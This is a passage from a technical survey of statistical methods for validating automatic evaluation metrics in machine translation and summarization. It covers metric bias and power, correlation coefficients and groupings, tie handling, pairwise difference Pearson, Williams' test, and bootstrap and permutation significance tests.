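where *b* is the metric's bias for this pair of systems and σ is the standard deviation of its per-segment differences. Only the noise depends on *M*. Chance errors on individual segments partly cancel in the average, but if the metric consistently overrates one system's style, each new segment repeats the same mistake.

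Bias explains why MetricX, scoring 880 segments, had less power to separate some pairs of systems than human ratings of 80 segments. Gao and colleagues found this on Czech-to-Ukrainian translations by 11 systems. People had rated every system on all 1,955 segments, so they treated the average human difference over the full set as the true difference. They drew the 880 segments at random in each of 1,000 trials and counted how often each method gave a significant result in the direction of the true difference.

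Power depends on the gap between two systems divided by its scatter, multiplied by the square root of the number of segments. For the metric to do worse on those pairs with 880 segments than people did with 80, it must have either favoured the wrong system or had a gap-to-scatter ratio less than √(80/880), or 30%, of the ratio in the human ratings.

These two faults have different consequences as the test set grows. Take a pair whose human gap is 0.3 standard deviations, so that 80 ratings give 85% power in a one-sided test at the 5% level. Suppose the metric shrinks the gap to 0.05 standard deviations, or reverses it to the same size in favour of the worse system:

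| Average gap under the metric | Significant result it produces | 88 segments | 880 segments | 8,800 segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, favouring the better system | Correct | 12% | 44% | over 99% |
| 0.05, favouring the worse system | Wrong | 12% | 44% | over 99% |

If a metric shrinks the gap between two systems, enough segments will still reveal the better one, but if it reverses the gap, a larger test set makes the wrong conclusion nearly certain. The percentages in the two rows are identical, so counting significant pairs cannot distinguish the metrics.

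Real metrics often put pairs of systems in the opposite order to human scores. For English–German at WMT22, Gao and colleagues report Kendall's tau between human and metric averages for 14 systems, which form 91 pairs. Of the 31 metrics, COMET-20 has the highest tau, 0.670, which corresponds to 15 reversed pairs. REUSE has the lowest, −0.363, which corresponds to 62. Some of COMET-20's reversals may involve systems that people can barely tell apart, but chance is unlikely to explain REUSE's result.

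Bias also makes confidence intervals unreliable. A 95% interval should contain the true difference in 95% of trials. Gao and colleagues tested this on GEMBA because its scores have the same range as the human ones, and its intervals contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. If every pair of systems had the same bias, that rate would imply a bias of about two and a half standard errors. Quadrupling the number of segments would halve the standard error, so the bias would be about five standard errors and the intervals would contain the true difference about 0.1% of the time. With a quarter of the segments, the intervals would be twice as wide and contain the true difference about 76% of the time.

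GEMBA can have low coverage and still rank systems correctly, because a point on its scale may not equal a point on the human raters' scale, even though both scales have the same range. If the true gap is 4 points and GEMBA gives 2, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.5, the interval misses the true gap but identifies the better system. The 30% coverage therefore shows that GEMBA alone cannot measure how much better a system is, while the MetricX result is more direct evidence about which system is better. Gao and colleagues used a small set of human ratings to correct GEMBA's scores. This restored coverage to nearly 95%, and the corrected intervals were still narrower than those from the human ratings alone.

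Human ratings are also a noisy reference, which makes false positives hard to interpret. In Wei and Jia's data, BERTScore found significant differences in more than half of the pairs that the human test judged non-significant. Some of those pairs probably do differ, but the human test lacked the power to show it. Finding out which ones requires more human ratings for the disputed pairs.

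## The correlation measures used to judge metrics

Researchers more often judge a metric by its correlation with human scores than by the system pairs it wrongly separates. A correlation measure combines a coefficient with a way of grouping the scores, and changing either can change which metric ranks best.

### Three coefficients

Suppose a metric gives *n* outputs the scores $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and people give them $z_1, \dots, z_n$. Pearson's *r* is the covariance of the two lists divided by the product of their standard deviations:

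$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(z_i - \bar{z})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \, \sum_i (z_i - \bar{z})^2}}$$

Pearson's *r* equals 1 when the paired scores lie on a rising straight line and −1 when they lie on a falling one. It depends on the relative distances between scores but not on their unit or zero point, so a metric that runs from 0 to 1 can correlate perfectly with ratings from 0 to 100. A few extreme scores can therefore dominate the result. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) examined this problem for unusually bad translation systems.

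Spearman's ρ is Pearson's *r* applied to ranks. It discards the distances between scores but still registers how many places an output is out of position. If there are no ties and $d_i$ is the difference between an output's two ranks, it simplifies to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

Kendall's τ keeps only the order within each pair of outputs. A pair is concordant if the metric and the people put it in the same order, and discordant if they put it in opposite orders. With *C* concordant and *D* discordant pairs, the usual version, τ-b, is

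$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(C + D + T_x)(C + D + T_z)}}$$

where $T_x$ counts pairs tied only under the metric and $T_z$ pairs tied only in the human scores. Without ties, τ-b is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so a value of 0.6 means that 80% are right.

The three coefficients can disagree about which of two metrics is better:

| | Scores of five outputs | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall |
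|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 | | | |
| Metric A | 2, 1, 4, 3, 10 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Metric B | 1, 5, 8, 9, 10 | 0.76 | 1 | 1 |

Metric A gets the distances between outputs nearly right but swaps two pairs of neighbours. Metric B orders every pair correctly but misses how far ahead the best output is. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) advises reporting both Pearson and Kendall when distances and order both matter.

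### Four groupings

A correlation coefficient compares two lists, but the metric scores $x_{ij}$ and human scores $z_{ij}$, for system *i* on input *j*, form two tables. There are four common ways to turn these tables into lists. In the formulas, *c* is any of the three coefficients, and the last column shows each grouping for SummEval's 16 systems and 100 inputs.

| Grouping | Formula | On SummEval |
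|---|---|---|
| Global | $c\big((x_{ij})_{i,j},\ (z_{ij})_{i,j}\big)$ | One correlation over 1,600 outputs |
| Input level | $\frac{1}{M}\sum_j c\big((x_{ij})_i,\ (z_{ij})_i\big)$ | Average of 100 correlations, each over 16 outputs |
| Item level | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i c\big((x_{ij})_j,\ (z_{ij})_j\big)$ | Average of 16 correlations, each over 100 outputs |
| System level | $c\big((\bar{x}_i)_i,\ (\bar{z}_i)_i\big)$ | One correlation over 16 system means |

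Each grouping tests a different ability. System-level correlation shows whether the metric ranks whole systems as people do, which matters when choosing a system to adopt. Input-level correlation shows whether the metric can tell which of several outputs for the same input is better, which matters when a program generates many candidate translations and keeps one. Item-level correlation shows whether the metric can tell a single system's good outputs from its bad ones, for example to decide which of them a person should check. Global correlation shows whether the metric can compare any two outputs, whichever systems and inputs they come from, which matters when a fixed quality threshold is applied to everything.

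(Input-level and item-level values are averages of correlations. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, point out that such an average is not strictly a correlation itself, so textbook formulas for its uncertainty may not apply.)

The groupings can even disagree about the sign. Take three systems on an easy and a hard input:

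| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy input, human score | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Easy input, metric score | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Hard input, human score | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Hard input, metric score | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

People prefer A to B and B to C on both inputs, but the metric ranks them in the reverse order each time. It still scores every output for the easy input higher than every output for the hard one, as people do.

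| Grouping | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input level | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| System level | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Global | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Item level | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Two points always lie on a straight line, so the item-level values are trivial, but the global values are not. Nine of the 15 pairs of outputs compare the easy input with the hard one, and the metric orders all nine correctly. A metric that ranks every system backwards therefore looks good under two of the four groupings, because both correlations are higher when a metric separates easy inputs from hard ones.

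This also happens with real metrics, though less dramatically. For English–German at WMT22, Gao, Sicilia and Shi report that the metric REUSE has a Pearson correlation of −0.65 at system level and −0.10 at input level, but 0.05 globally and 0.06 at item level.

### What "segment level" means

Researchers often report a "segment-level" correlation, which can refer to any grouping except system level. WMT has usually used the term to mean input level, but according to Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, it used global grouping in 2021 and all three groupings in 2022. In *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation* (2026), which follows the rules of a speech-translation competition, the term means Kendall's τ-b computed within each source segment and averaged over segments. WMT (2026) says it will rank entries in its score-prediction task by correlation at "both the segment and system levels",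 but that phrase alone doesn't specify the grouping or the coefficient.

The more specific names are confusing too:

| Grouping | Other names |
|---|---|
| Global | No grouping |
| Input level | Group by item, segment-wise, summary level |
| Item level | Group by system |

"Group by item" refers to the input level, not the item level, because "item" there means the source segment. In summarization, "summary level" usually means the input level, but some earlier work used it for global correlation. Only the formula reliably shows which correlation is meant.

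### Twelve measures, twelve rankings

Combining three coefficients with four groupings gives twelve correlation measures. Gao, Hu and colleagues used each measure to rank 32 metrics on SummEval, then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. No two measures produced the same ranking, and rankings differed more when the groupings differed than when only the coefficients did. Results were similar on five other datasets covering translation, dialogue, stories and text generated from data.

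Some reordering is unavoidable among 32 metrics, several of which are close variants of one another, and the mere fact that two rankings differ does not matter much. But a change of grouping can move a metric much further than near-ties would explain. The table uses Gao, Sicilia and Shi's results for 30 metrics on English–Russian at WMT22, all with Pearson's *r*:

| Metric | Input level | Global | Item level | System level |
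|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX (an early version) | 0.471 (1st) | 0.416 (6th) | 0.385 (8th) | 0.979 (1st) |
| COMET-QE | 0.245 (23rd) | 0.439 (4th) | 0.429 (4th) | 0.483 (29th) |
| chrF | 0.264 (21st) | 0.168 (23rd) | 0.150 (23rd) | 0.874 (10th) |

COMET-QE predicts translation quality from the source and the translation, without a human reference. It ranks high under the two groupings that reward a metric for identifying hard inputs, but near the bottom at system level. On English–German, it ranks 9th and 10th of 31 under those groupings and 28th at system level, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. COMET-QE is probably better at identifying which sentences are hard to translate than which systems translate them well.

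The choice can also change which metrics come out ahead in a competition. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie et al., 2025) reports that large language models performed strongly at the system level, while older reference-based metrics beat them at the segment level.

### Tied scores

Ties are common in human scores, especially when the systems are good. At WMT22, where annotators marked individual errors, all error-free translations got the same score. When Deutsch, Foster and Freitag compared translations of the same segment, 53% of English–German pairs had tied human scores, and in 40% of pairs neither translation had an error. Metrics differ widely in how often they produce ties. MetricX tied 0.7% of the pairs, while GEMBA with GPT-4 tied 70% and MaTESe, which marks errors as the annotators do, tied 72%.

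Kendall's τ-b gives a metric no credit for tying two translations that people also scored equally. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag illustrate this with six translations whose human scores are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, which puts one of the 15 pairs in the wrong order. Another scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which separates six pairs that people tied. τ-b is 0.78 for the first metric and 0.77 for the second. An older variant, which WMT used in seven of the years from 2010 to 2020, leaves out the pairs that people tied and counts any other tie by the metric as an error. It gives the first metric 0.78 and the second a perfect 1.

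Ties cause a worse problem at input level. If a metric gives all the translations of a segment the same score, the τ-b, Pearson and Spearman correlations for that segment are all zero divided by zero, and in practice researchers leave the segment out of the average. A metric can therefore raise its average correlation by giving the same score to every translation of a difficult segment. MaTESe had a higher τ-b than MetricX on English–German, 0.281 against 0.270, but its average covered 773 segments and MetricX's covered 1,133. On the same 773 segments, MetricX scored 0.296.

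Deutsch, Foster and Freitag propose replacing τ with pairwise accuracy, the share of all pairs that the metric either orders correctly or correctly ties:

$$\mathrm{acc}_{eq} = \frac{C + T_{xz}}{C + D + T_x + T_z + T_{xz}}$$

Here $T_{xz}$ counts pairs tied under both. In the six-translation example, accuracy is 0.93 for the first metric and 0.60 for the second, and it is defined even when every score is the same. (A system-level version, where ties hardly ever occur, is older.)

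Accuracy alone would be unfair to metrics like MetricX, which give scores with many decimal places and almost never tie. *Tie calibration* corrects for this by treating two translations as tied if their metric scores differ by no more than a threshold ε. It tries every score difference in the data as ε and keeps the value that gives the highest accuracy.

Suppose a third metric scores the six translations 0.01, 0.03, 0.02, 0.04, 0.5 and 0.9. Without calibration, its accuracy is 0.60, because it gives the four equal translations different scores. With ε at 0.03, those four become ties, the other pairs stay in order, and accuracy rises to 1. Calibration raises the accuracy of the metric with scores from 0 to 5 only to 0.67, because its scores are evenly spaced and any ε that ties the equal translations also ties some unequal ones.

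On the real English–German data, how a correlation measure treats ties determines where it ranks metrics that often give tied scores. The ranking includes 17 metrics and a constant that gives every translation the same score.

| Metric | Kendall's τ-b | Older WMT variant | Accuracy with tie calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX | 0.270 (4th) | 0.381 (1st) | 0.605 (1st) |
| MaTESe | 0.281 (2nd) | −0.459 (16th) | 0.582 (4th) |
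| GEMBA with GPT-4 | 0.322 (1st) | −0.367 (15th) | 0.573 (6th) |
| REUSE | −0.074 (18th) | −0.134 (13th) | 0.534 (17th) |
| Constant score | 0.000 (17th) | −1.000 (18th) | 0.534 (18th) |

MaTESe's result under the older variant is weak evidence of its quality, because breaking its ties at random would have raised its score from −0.459 to about 0.15.

Tie calibration has its own drawbacks. It chooses ε on the same data used to rank the metrics, and the best value may not suit other data. For English–German, the ε chosen for one metric on the previous year's data changed its accuracy by only about 2%. For Chinese–English it transferred badly, probably because the share of tied human scores had risen from 23% to 41%. Ties can also be inconsistent. With ε at 1, a score of 2 ties with both 1 and 3, but 1 and 3 do not tie with each other.

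The narrow range of the results is a bigger drawback. A large enough ε ties everything and gives any metric the same score as a constant, so no metric can fall below the share of human ties, here 0.534. The best metric is only seven points above that, and REUSE, which orders translations slightly worse than chance, looks the same as a constant. On English–Spanish at WMT24, where even more human scores were tied, all 26 metrics fell between 0.680 and 0.689. The measure is still used, and *TermJudge* (2026), which introduces a metric for specialist terminology, reports it for individual segments.

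### Correlating differences between systems

Pairwise accuracy penalizes a metric as much for misordering two nearly equal translations as for ranking a very bad translation above a good one. Pearson's *r* accounts for the size of errors, but *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025) explains why neither of its usual groupings suits the comparison of individual translations. Input-level grouping computes a separate correlation for each input, using only a dozen or two translations, and rescales their scores to the same spread. If all but one are perfect and the last has a trivial error, that error becomes an extreme outlier. Global correlation avoids this by putting all translations on one scale, but it compares translations of different sentences.

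Their alternative, Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP), starts from an algebraic fact. Replacing a list of scores with all the differences between them doubles the variances and the covariance, so Pearson's *r* stays the same. Global Pearson is therefore already a correlation of differences, including differences between translations of different inputs. PDP removes those and keeps the rest:

$$\mathrm{PDP} = r\Big(\big\{(x_{ij} - x_{kj},\ z_{ij} - z_{kj})\big\}_{\,i,k = 1,\dots,N;\ j = 1,\dots,M}\Big)$$

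Each pair of systems *i* and *k* appears in both directions, so the result does not depend on the order of the systems. By the same algebra, PDP equals the global Pearson correlation after subtracting each input's average from its scores. This makes PDP easy to compute and shows why tracking input difficulty does not raise a metric's PDP. PDP is −1 for the metric in the earlier example that ranks three systems backwards.

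PDP gives more weight to inputs whose translations vary more in score, whereas input-level Pearson weights all inputs equally. Suppose three translations of one sentence have human scores of 0, 0 and −1, and the metric gives them 0.90, 0.90 and 0.92. The metric scores the translation with the small error slightly higher than the others, so the correlation is −1. Three translations of another sentence have human scores of 0, −5 and −25, and the metric gives them 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, so the correlation is 1. Input-level Pearson averages the two correlations to 0. PDP is 0.996, because nearly all the variation comes from the second sentence.

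Nobody knows the true ranking of metrics, so DiIanni and Deutsch looked for cases where the right answer is fairly clear. One is a deliberately handicapped "sentinel" metric, which sees only the translation and not the source or a reference. It can judge fluency but has no way to check the meaning, so it should rank low. The table shows its place among 26 metrics at WMT24:

| Languages | Input-level Pearson | Global Pearson | Accuracy with tie calibration | PDP |
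|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 11th | 10th | 6th | 16th |
| Japanese–Chinese | 22nd | 19th | 12th | 21st |
| English–Spanish | 11th | 8th | 10th | 7th |

PDP does best on English–German, about as well as input-level Pearson on Japanese–Chinese, and worst on English–Spanish. DiIanni and Deutsch reasonably discount the Spanish result because so many of its human scores are tied, but the two remaining language pairs do not support their conclusion that PDP "consistently outperforms" the alternatives. The evidence against global Pearson is stronger. Another sentinel uses only the source sentence, so it gives all translations of that sentence the same score. It ranked 13th on English–German under global Pearson, ahead of BERTScore, but scored 0 under PDP.

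If people judge translations better than metrics do, a good correlation measure should rank a second set of human ratings high. On English–German data from WMT23, PDP ranked two such sets 1st and 2nd among 34 entries. Global Pearson ranked them 4th and 1st, tie-calibrated accuracy 5th and 8th, and input-level Pearson 9th and 15th. This favours PDP, though not decisively over global Pearson. However, a metric trained on many people's ratings could, in principle, predict one annotator better than a second annotator does.

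PDP and pairwise accuracy differ most clearly in which errors they weight most heavily. DiIanni and Deutsch built 23 artificial metrics, each of which detects one category of human-marked error perfectly and ignores the rest. The English–German data contain 1,884 punctuation errors, with an average penalty of 0.14 points, and 39 cases of text so bad that it hardly counts as a translation, with a penalty of 25 points each. Pairwise accuracy ranks the punctuation detector 3rd and the detector of failed translations 16th, while PDP ranks them 15th and 2nd. Across all the categories, PDP correlates more strongly with the average penalty (a Spearman correlation of 0.74, against 0.30 for accuracy), and accuracy correlates more strongly with the number of errors (0.66, against 0.40 for PDP).

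The better behaviour depends on the use. A developer who wants to avoid serious mistranslations needs a metric that catches the 39 failures. Someone choosing among several nearly perfect translations cares about small differences, but PDP gives these little weight.

The same reliance on large differences affects how PDP responds to faulty data. When DiIanni and Deutsch added random noise to the human scores and correlated the noisy scores with the originals, PDP and global Pearson fell the least of the four measures. When they changed a single score to an extreme value, the same two measures were affected most. DiIanni and Deutsch consider extreme values the lesser problem, because a researcher can find and cap them by inspecting the data but cannot remove ordinary noise that way.

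## Testing whether one metric agrees with people better than another

Whichever correlation measure is used, one of two metrics will usually correlate better with human scores, but its lead may be due to chance. To check this, a significance test has to apply to the difference between the two correlations. In *Testing for Significance of Increased Correlation with Human Judgment*, Graham and Baldwin (2014) reject the practice of testing each correlation against zero and preferring the metric that passes. They argue that nearly every translation metric correlates with human scores better than chance, and that two correlations may be too close to separate even if only one is significant.

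### Why the two correlations are not independent

The textbook way to compare two correlations, Fisher's r-to-z transformation, assumes that they come from separate samples. But two metrics score the same outputs, and researchers compare both with the same human scores. If annotators happen to underrate a good system, both correlations tend to fall. Some of this shared noise cancels in the difference between the correlations, as it does when two systems answer the same inputs, so a test for separate samples overestimates the uncertainty.

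Metrics that correlate strongly with human scores also correlate with each other. If two metrics correlate with the human scores at 0.95 and 0.85, their correlation with each other is at least 0.64. Graham and Baldwin examined metrics for Spanish–English translation and found that many pairs had a correlation above 0.9.

### Williams' test

Graham and Baldwin proposed using a test that Williams published in 1959. It uses three Pearson correlations across *n* systems: each metric's correlation with the human scores ($r_{13}$ and $r_{23}$) and the correlation between the two metrics ($r_{12}$).

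$$t = \frac{(r_{13} - r_{23})\sqrt{(n-1)(1+r_{12})}}{\sqrt{2K\,\dfrac{n-1}{n-3} + \dfrac{(r_{13}+r_{23})^2}{4}(1-r_{12})^3}}$$

$$K = 1 - r_{12}^2 - r_{13}^2 - r_{23}^2 + 2\,r_{12}\,r_{13}\,r_{23}$$

If the true correlations are equal, *t* follows a t-distribution with *n* − 3 degrees of freedom. *K* is close to zero when two of the three lists of scores nearly determine the third, and a small *K* makes *t* large. The table gives one-sided p-values for 16 systems and a gap of 0.10 between the two metrics' correlations with people:

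| Correlation between the two metrics | 0.95 against 0.85 | 0.65 against 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored (Fisher's test for separate samples) | 0.07 | 0.34 |
| 0.80 | 0.035 | 0.23 |
| 0.90 | 0.012 | 0.15 |
| 0.95 | 0.0004 | 0.07 |

A given gap between two metrics' agreement with people is stronger evidence of a real difference when the metrics are more alike. Graham and Baldwin warn against ranking metrics by how many others they significantly outperform, because tests are more powerful for a metric that resembles many others. For the same reason, the share of metric pairs that a correlation measure separates depends partly on how alike the metrics in the set are.

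Graham and Baldwin applied the test to metrics from the 2012 WMT competition. The share of metric pairs that differed significantly ranged from 3% for Czech–English to 82% for English–French. TerrorCat had the highest correlation for Spanish–English, but it was not significantly better than the next four metrics. Only about a third of the metrics significantly outperformed BLEU on a given language pair, and none did so on every pair.

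WMT's organisers later adopted the test and declared a metric a winner if no other metric significantly outperformed it. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) notes that this rule produced nine joint winners for Chinese–English in 2017.

Williams' test assumes normally distributed scores, and it applies to a single correlation, not to the average of many that input-level grouping produces. Deutsch and colleagues, in their 2021 study of summarization metrics, argue that the normality assumption is generally false, though their own results are more mixed. At system level, a normality test rejected the assumption for 11 of 13 metrics on SummEval, but for only two on TAC 2008 (58 systems, 48 inputs) and none on REALSumm (25 systems, 100 inputs). Tests on so few systems can miss moderate departures from normality, so the TAC 2008 and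 REALSumm results don't show that the assumption holds there.

### Resampling systems, inputs or both

Deutsch and colleagues replaced the formula with resampling, which works for any coefficient and grouping and does not require normal scores. A bootstrap interval for one metric's correlation takes four steps:

1. Draw *N* systems at random, with replacement, from the *N* available, and draw *M* inputs in the same way.
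2. Build a new table of metric scores and a new table of human scores from the chosen rows and columns.
3. Compute the correlation between the new tables.
4. Repeat many times, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the correlations as the ends of the 95% interval.

With 16 systems, each draw contains only about ten different ones, several of them repeated. One can also draw only systems and keep all the inputs, or draw only inputs and keep all the systems. To compare two metrics, one uses the same drawn systems and inputs for both and examines the distribution of the difference between their correlations.

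The permutation test first standardises each metric's scores to the same mean and spread. Otherwise, swapping scores between a metric that runs from 0 to 1 and one that runs from 0 to 100 would produce lists that reflected the original scale more than quality. The test then works as it does for two systems, except that it swaps scores between the two metrics, compares their correlations and counts only gaps in the same direction as the real one.

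The choice of what to draw or swap determines which conclusion the result is meant to support:

| What varies | Bootstrap | Permutation | Intended conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | Draw systems, keep all inputs | Swap all of a system's scores together | Other systems on these inputs |
| Inputs | Draw inputs, keep all systems | Swap all scores for an input together | These systems on other inputs |
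| Both | Draw systems and inputs | Swap the scores of each output separately | Other systems on other inputs |

Suppose four systems have average human scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Metric A also gives them averages of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and metric B gives them 2, 1, 4 and 3. Kendall's tau is 1 for A and 0.33 for B. Swapping by system allows 16 patterns, and only the original one gives A a lead as large as 0.67. The p-value is therefore 1/16, or 0.0625, so even a perfect metric could not pass this test at the 5% level with only four systems. (The published pseudocode counts only strictly larger gaps, which would make the p-value zero here. Counting equal gaps as well is safer, especially with tau, which takes few distinct values.)

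### How well the intervals predict new data

To find out which bootstrap to trust, Deutsch and colleagues split the systems and the inputs of each dataset into random halves. They computed a 95% interval from one half of each and checked whether it contained the correlation in the other halves, repeating this 1,000 times. The metric was QAEval, which generates questions from a reference summary and checks how many of them the new summary answers. The table shows how often the interval contained the other correlation at system level, using Pearson's *r*:

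| Method | TAC 2008 | SummEval | REALSumm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw inputs only | 58% | 70% | 68% |
| Draw systems only | 76% | 81% | 80% |
| Draw both | 82% | 98% | 94% |
| Fisher's formula | 72% | 87% | 85% |

Deutsch and colleagues conclude that drawing both is best by comparing these figures with 95%, which is too high a benchmark. A 95% interval should contain the true correlation 95% of the time, but the correlation in the other half is itself a noisy estimate. If both halves have the same roughly normal error, a correct interval contains that estimate only about 83% of the time. Compared with 83%, drawing both is accurate on TAC 2008 but gives intervals that are too wide on the other two datasets, where drawing only systems and Fisher's formula both come closer.

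Resampling only the inputs fails by either standard. Its intervals are much too narrow for new systems, which shows that the choice of systems contributes more uncertainty than the choice of inputs. At input level, coverage was 88% to 93% when resampling both systems and inputs, and 62% to 73% when resampling only one of them. Fisher's formula reached 100% because its intervals were too wide to be useful.

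### Which test detects a worse metric

For the second simulation, Deutsch and colleagues needed two metrics, one known to be better than the other. They used ROUGE-1, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference, and a damaged version that uses only a random *k*% of the summary's words. The damaged version should be worse whenever *k* is below 100. They compared the two versions on SummEval 1,000 times for each value of *k* and counted how often each test found the intact metric significantly better.

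Swapping single outputs had the most power at every value of *k*, at both system and input level. The bootstrap that resamples both systems and inputs had less power at input level and almost none at system level. Williams' test almost never detected the difference at either level.

Deutsch and colleagues attribute the failure of Williams' test to the low correlations of summarization metrics. ROUGE-1 had a system-level correlation of about 0.6 with human scores, whereas the German–English metrics at WMT 2019 averaged 0.9. On the WMT data, Williams' test found 81 significant differences among 231 pairs of metrics. When Deutsch and colleagues lowered the correlations to an average of 0.6, only 3 remained significant.

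This sensitivity to the size of the correlations is not in itself a fault. The standard error of Pearson's *r* is roughly

$$\frac{1 - r^2}{\sqrt{n-1}}$$

With 16 systems, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.05 when *r* is 0.9 and 0.17 when *r* is 0.6. A gap of 0.10 between two metrics is therefore much weaker evidence when their correlations are near 0.6 than when they are near 0.9, and any test that treats the systems as a sample has to account for this. The bootstrap's near-zero power at system level is consistent with this sampling error.

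The success of single-output permutation at system level needs more scrutiny. After random swaps, about half of a system's 100 scores come from each metric, so its average under either shuffled metric is close to the midpoint of the two original averages. This makes the two shuffled metrics nearly identical and the gaps between their correlations small, so even a modest gap between the original metrics' correlations looks unusually large. With more inputs and the same 16 systems, the shuffled metrics would become even more alike, until almost any gap was significant.

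A test with this property cannot fully account for chance in the choice of systems, although Deutsch and colleagues expect its results to extend to new systems. Swapping whole systems better supports that conclusion. Their simulation also measured only power. Determining how much of the advantage is real would require the false positive rate for two metrics that are equally good over a wide range of systems but overrate different ones.

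Translation researchers have since adopted permutation by input, which treats the set of systems as fixed. In *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024) use it to sort metrics into significance clusters, following recent WMT practice. Starting with the best metric, they add metrics to the first cluster in rank order until one differs significantly from a metric already in it. That metric starts the second cluster, and the process repeats. They repeat the WMT organisers' warning that two metrics in different clusters may not differ significantly from each other.

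### How wide the intervals are in practice

ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of words, was among the most common summarization metrics. When Deutsch and colleagues resampled both systems and inputs on SummEval, the 95% interval for its system-level Kendall's tau ran from −0.09 to 0.84. This means ROUGE-2 could put anywhere from about 10 to about 65 of the 120 system pairs in the wrong order. The interval is probably somewhat too wide, because this bootstrap was cautious on SummEval, but even a much narrower one would leave ROUGE-2's quality in doubt.

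The interval for ROUGE-2 on TAC 2008 was far narrower, from 0.49 to 0.74, although that set has half as many inputs. The main reason is probably that it has 58 systems instead of 16. For a Pearson correlation of 0.6, Fisher's formula gives an interval from 0.15 to 0.84 with 16 systems and from 0.42 to 0.74 with 64.

Two metrics can differ significantly even when their intervals are wide and overlap, because the intervals do not account for noise that the metrics share. Using single-output permutation, Deutsch and colleagues found that QAEval and BERTScore significantly outperformed several other metrics at system level on TAC 2008 and SummEval, though not each other. No other metric consistently beat every version of ROUGE. On REALSumm, however, the ROUGE metrics did well. The REALSumm researchers had deliberately chosen a mix of summaries with high and low metric scores, which probably made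 the summaries easier to rank.

### Scoring metrics on the full test set

A metric can score an entire test set, even though people can rate only a small part of it. SummEval and REALSumm each have human ratings for 100 articles from a test set of 11,490. The usual method averages both the human and the metric scores over those 100 articles. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) kept the same human averages but averaged the metric scores over all 11,490 articles.

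This reduced the variance of the metrics' system averages by about 99%, as expected with 115 times as many inputs. The metrics' rankings of the systems became almost constant. Two random samples of 100 articles gave rankings with a tau of about 0.6 to 0.8 between them, and with the full test set tau approached 1. Human rankings remained unstable, with a tau of at most 0.85.

How much this narrows the intervals for the correlation depends on what one resamples:

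| What the bootstrap draws | Reduction in width, SummEval | Reduction in width, REALSumm |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs only | 51% | 16% |
| Systems and inputs | 14% | 12% |
| Systems only | 1% | 6% |

The 51% applies only if we are interested in the same 16 systems. For a metric that researchers will use on new systems, the gain is about an eighth to a seventh. The change is still worth making, because it requires no human effort and evaluates the scores that researchers report.

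The datasets also mix weak and strong systems, whereas researchers usually compare a new system with a close competitor, and no bootstrap corrects for this difference. In 23 summarization papers, the best two systems differed by an average of 0.49 ROUGE-1 points. When the 2022 study included only pairs of systems within 0.5 points of each other, ROUGE-1's tau was 0.08 on SummEval and 0 on REALSumm. BERTScore's tau on SummEval fell from 0.77 for all pairs to 0.42 for the closest fifth. A fifth of the pairs is only 24, so these estimates are rough, and the human ratings may not order such close systems correctly.

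### Collecting more human ratings

Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, tried to reduce the noise in the human scores. They split each reference summary into short facts, such as "Oscar is Brazilian", and asked crowdworkers only whether a system's summary contained each one. Agreement between annotators was 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.49 for SummEval's crowdworkers. Their largest test set has 500 news articles and 12 systems.

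They then measured how often a test can separate two metrics at different sample sizes. They took 20 metrics, which form 190 pairs, and drew random samples of articles. On each sample they ran a permutation test on the difference between the two metrics' system-level taus. They estimated power as the share of significant results, separately for small and large differences. Larger samples raised power and narrowed the intervals for individual metrics, but metrics with similar correlations remained hard to separate.

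(This kind of power includes any significant result, whether or not the better metric wins. It is discriminative power broken down by the size of the gap.)

The same pattern held for comparisons of systems. For two systems 1 to 2 points apart in ROUGE-1 recall, a test on the human scores had a power of about 0.20 with 100 articles and 0.50 with 500.

More articles cannot make up for a small number of systems. Twelve systems form only 66 pairs, so reversing one pair changes tau by 0.03. G-Eval, a metric that prompts a language model for a score, had a tau of 0.779 when it used GPT-4, and ROUGE-1 had 0.788. That gap of 0.009 is smaller than the change from reversing one pair.

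### Comparing language models as judges

Language models that score other systems' outputs are also metrics, and researchers compare them with the same tests. *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?* (2024) uses Williams' test to compare models that rate short stories. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) uses a paired bootstrap on the difference in Spearman's ρ between evaluators of 30 venture projects. Gemini 2.5 Pro led GPT-5 by 0.03, with a p-value of 0.69. With only 30 projects, even large gaps are uncertain. Gemini's lead of 0.29 over one human expert had a p-value of 0.063, which is significant only at the study's lenient 10% level.

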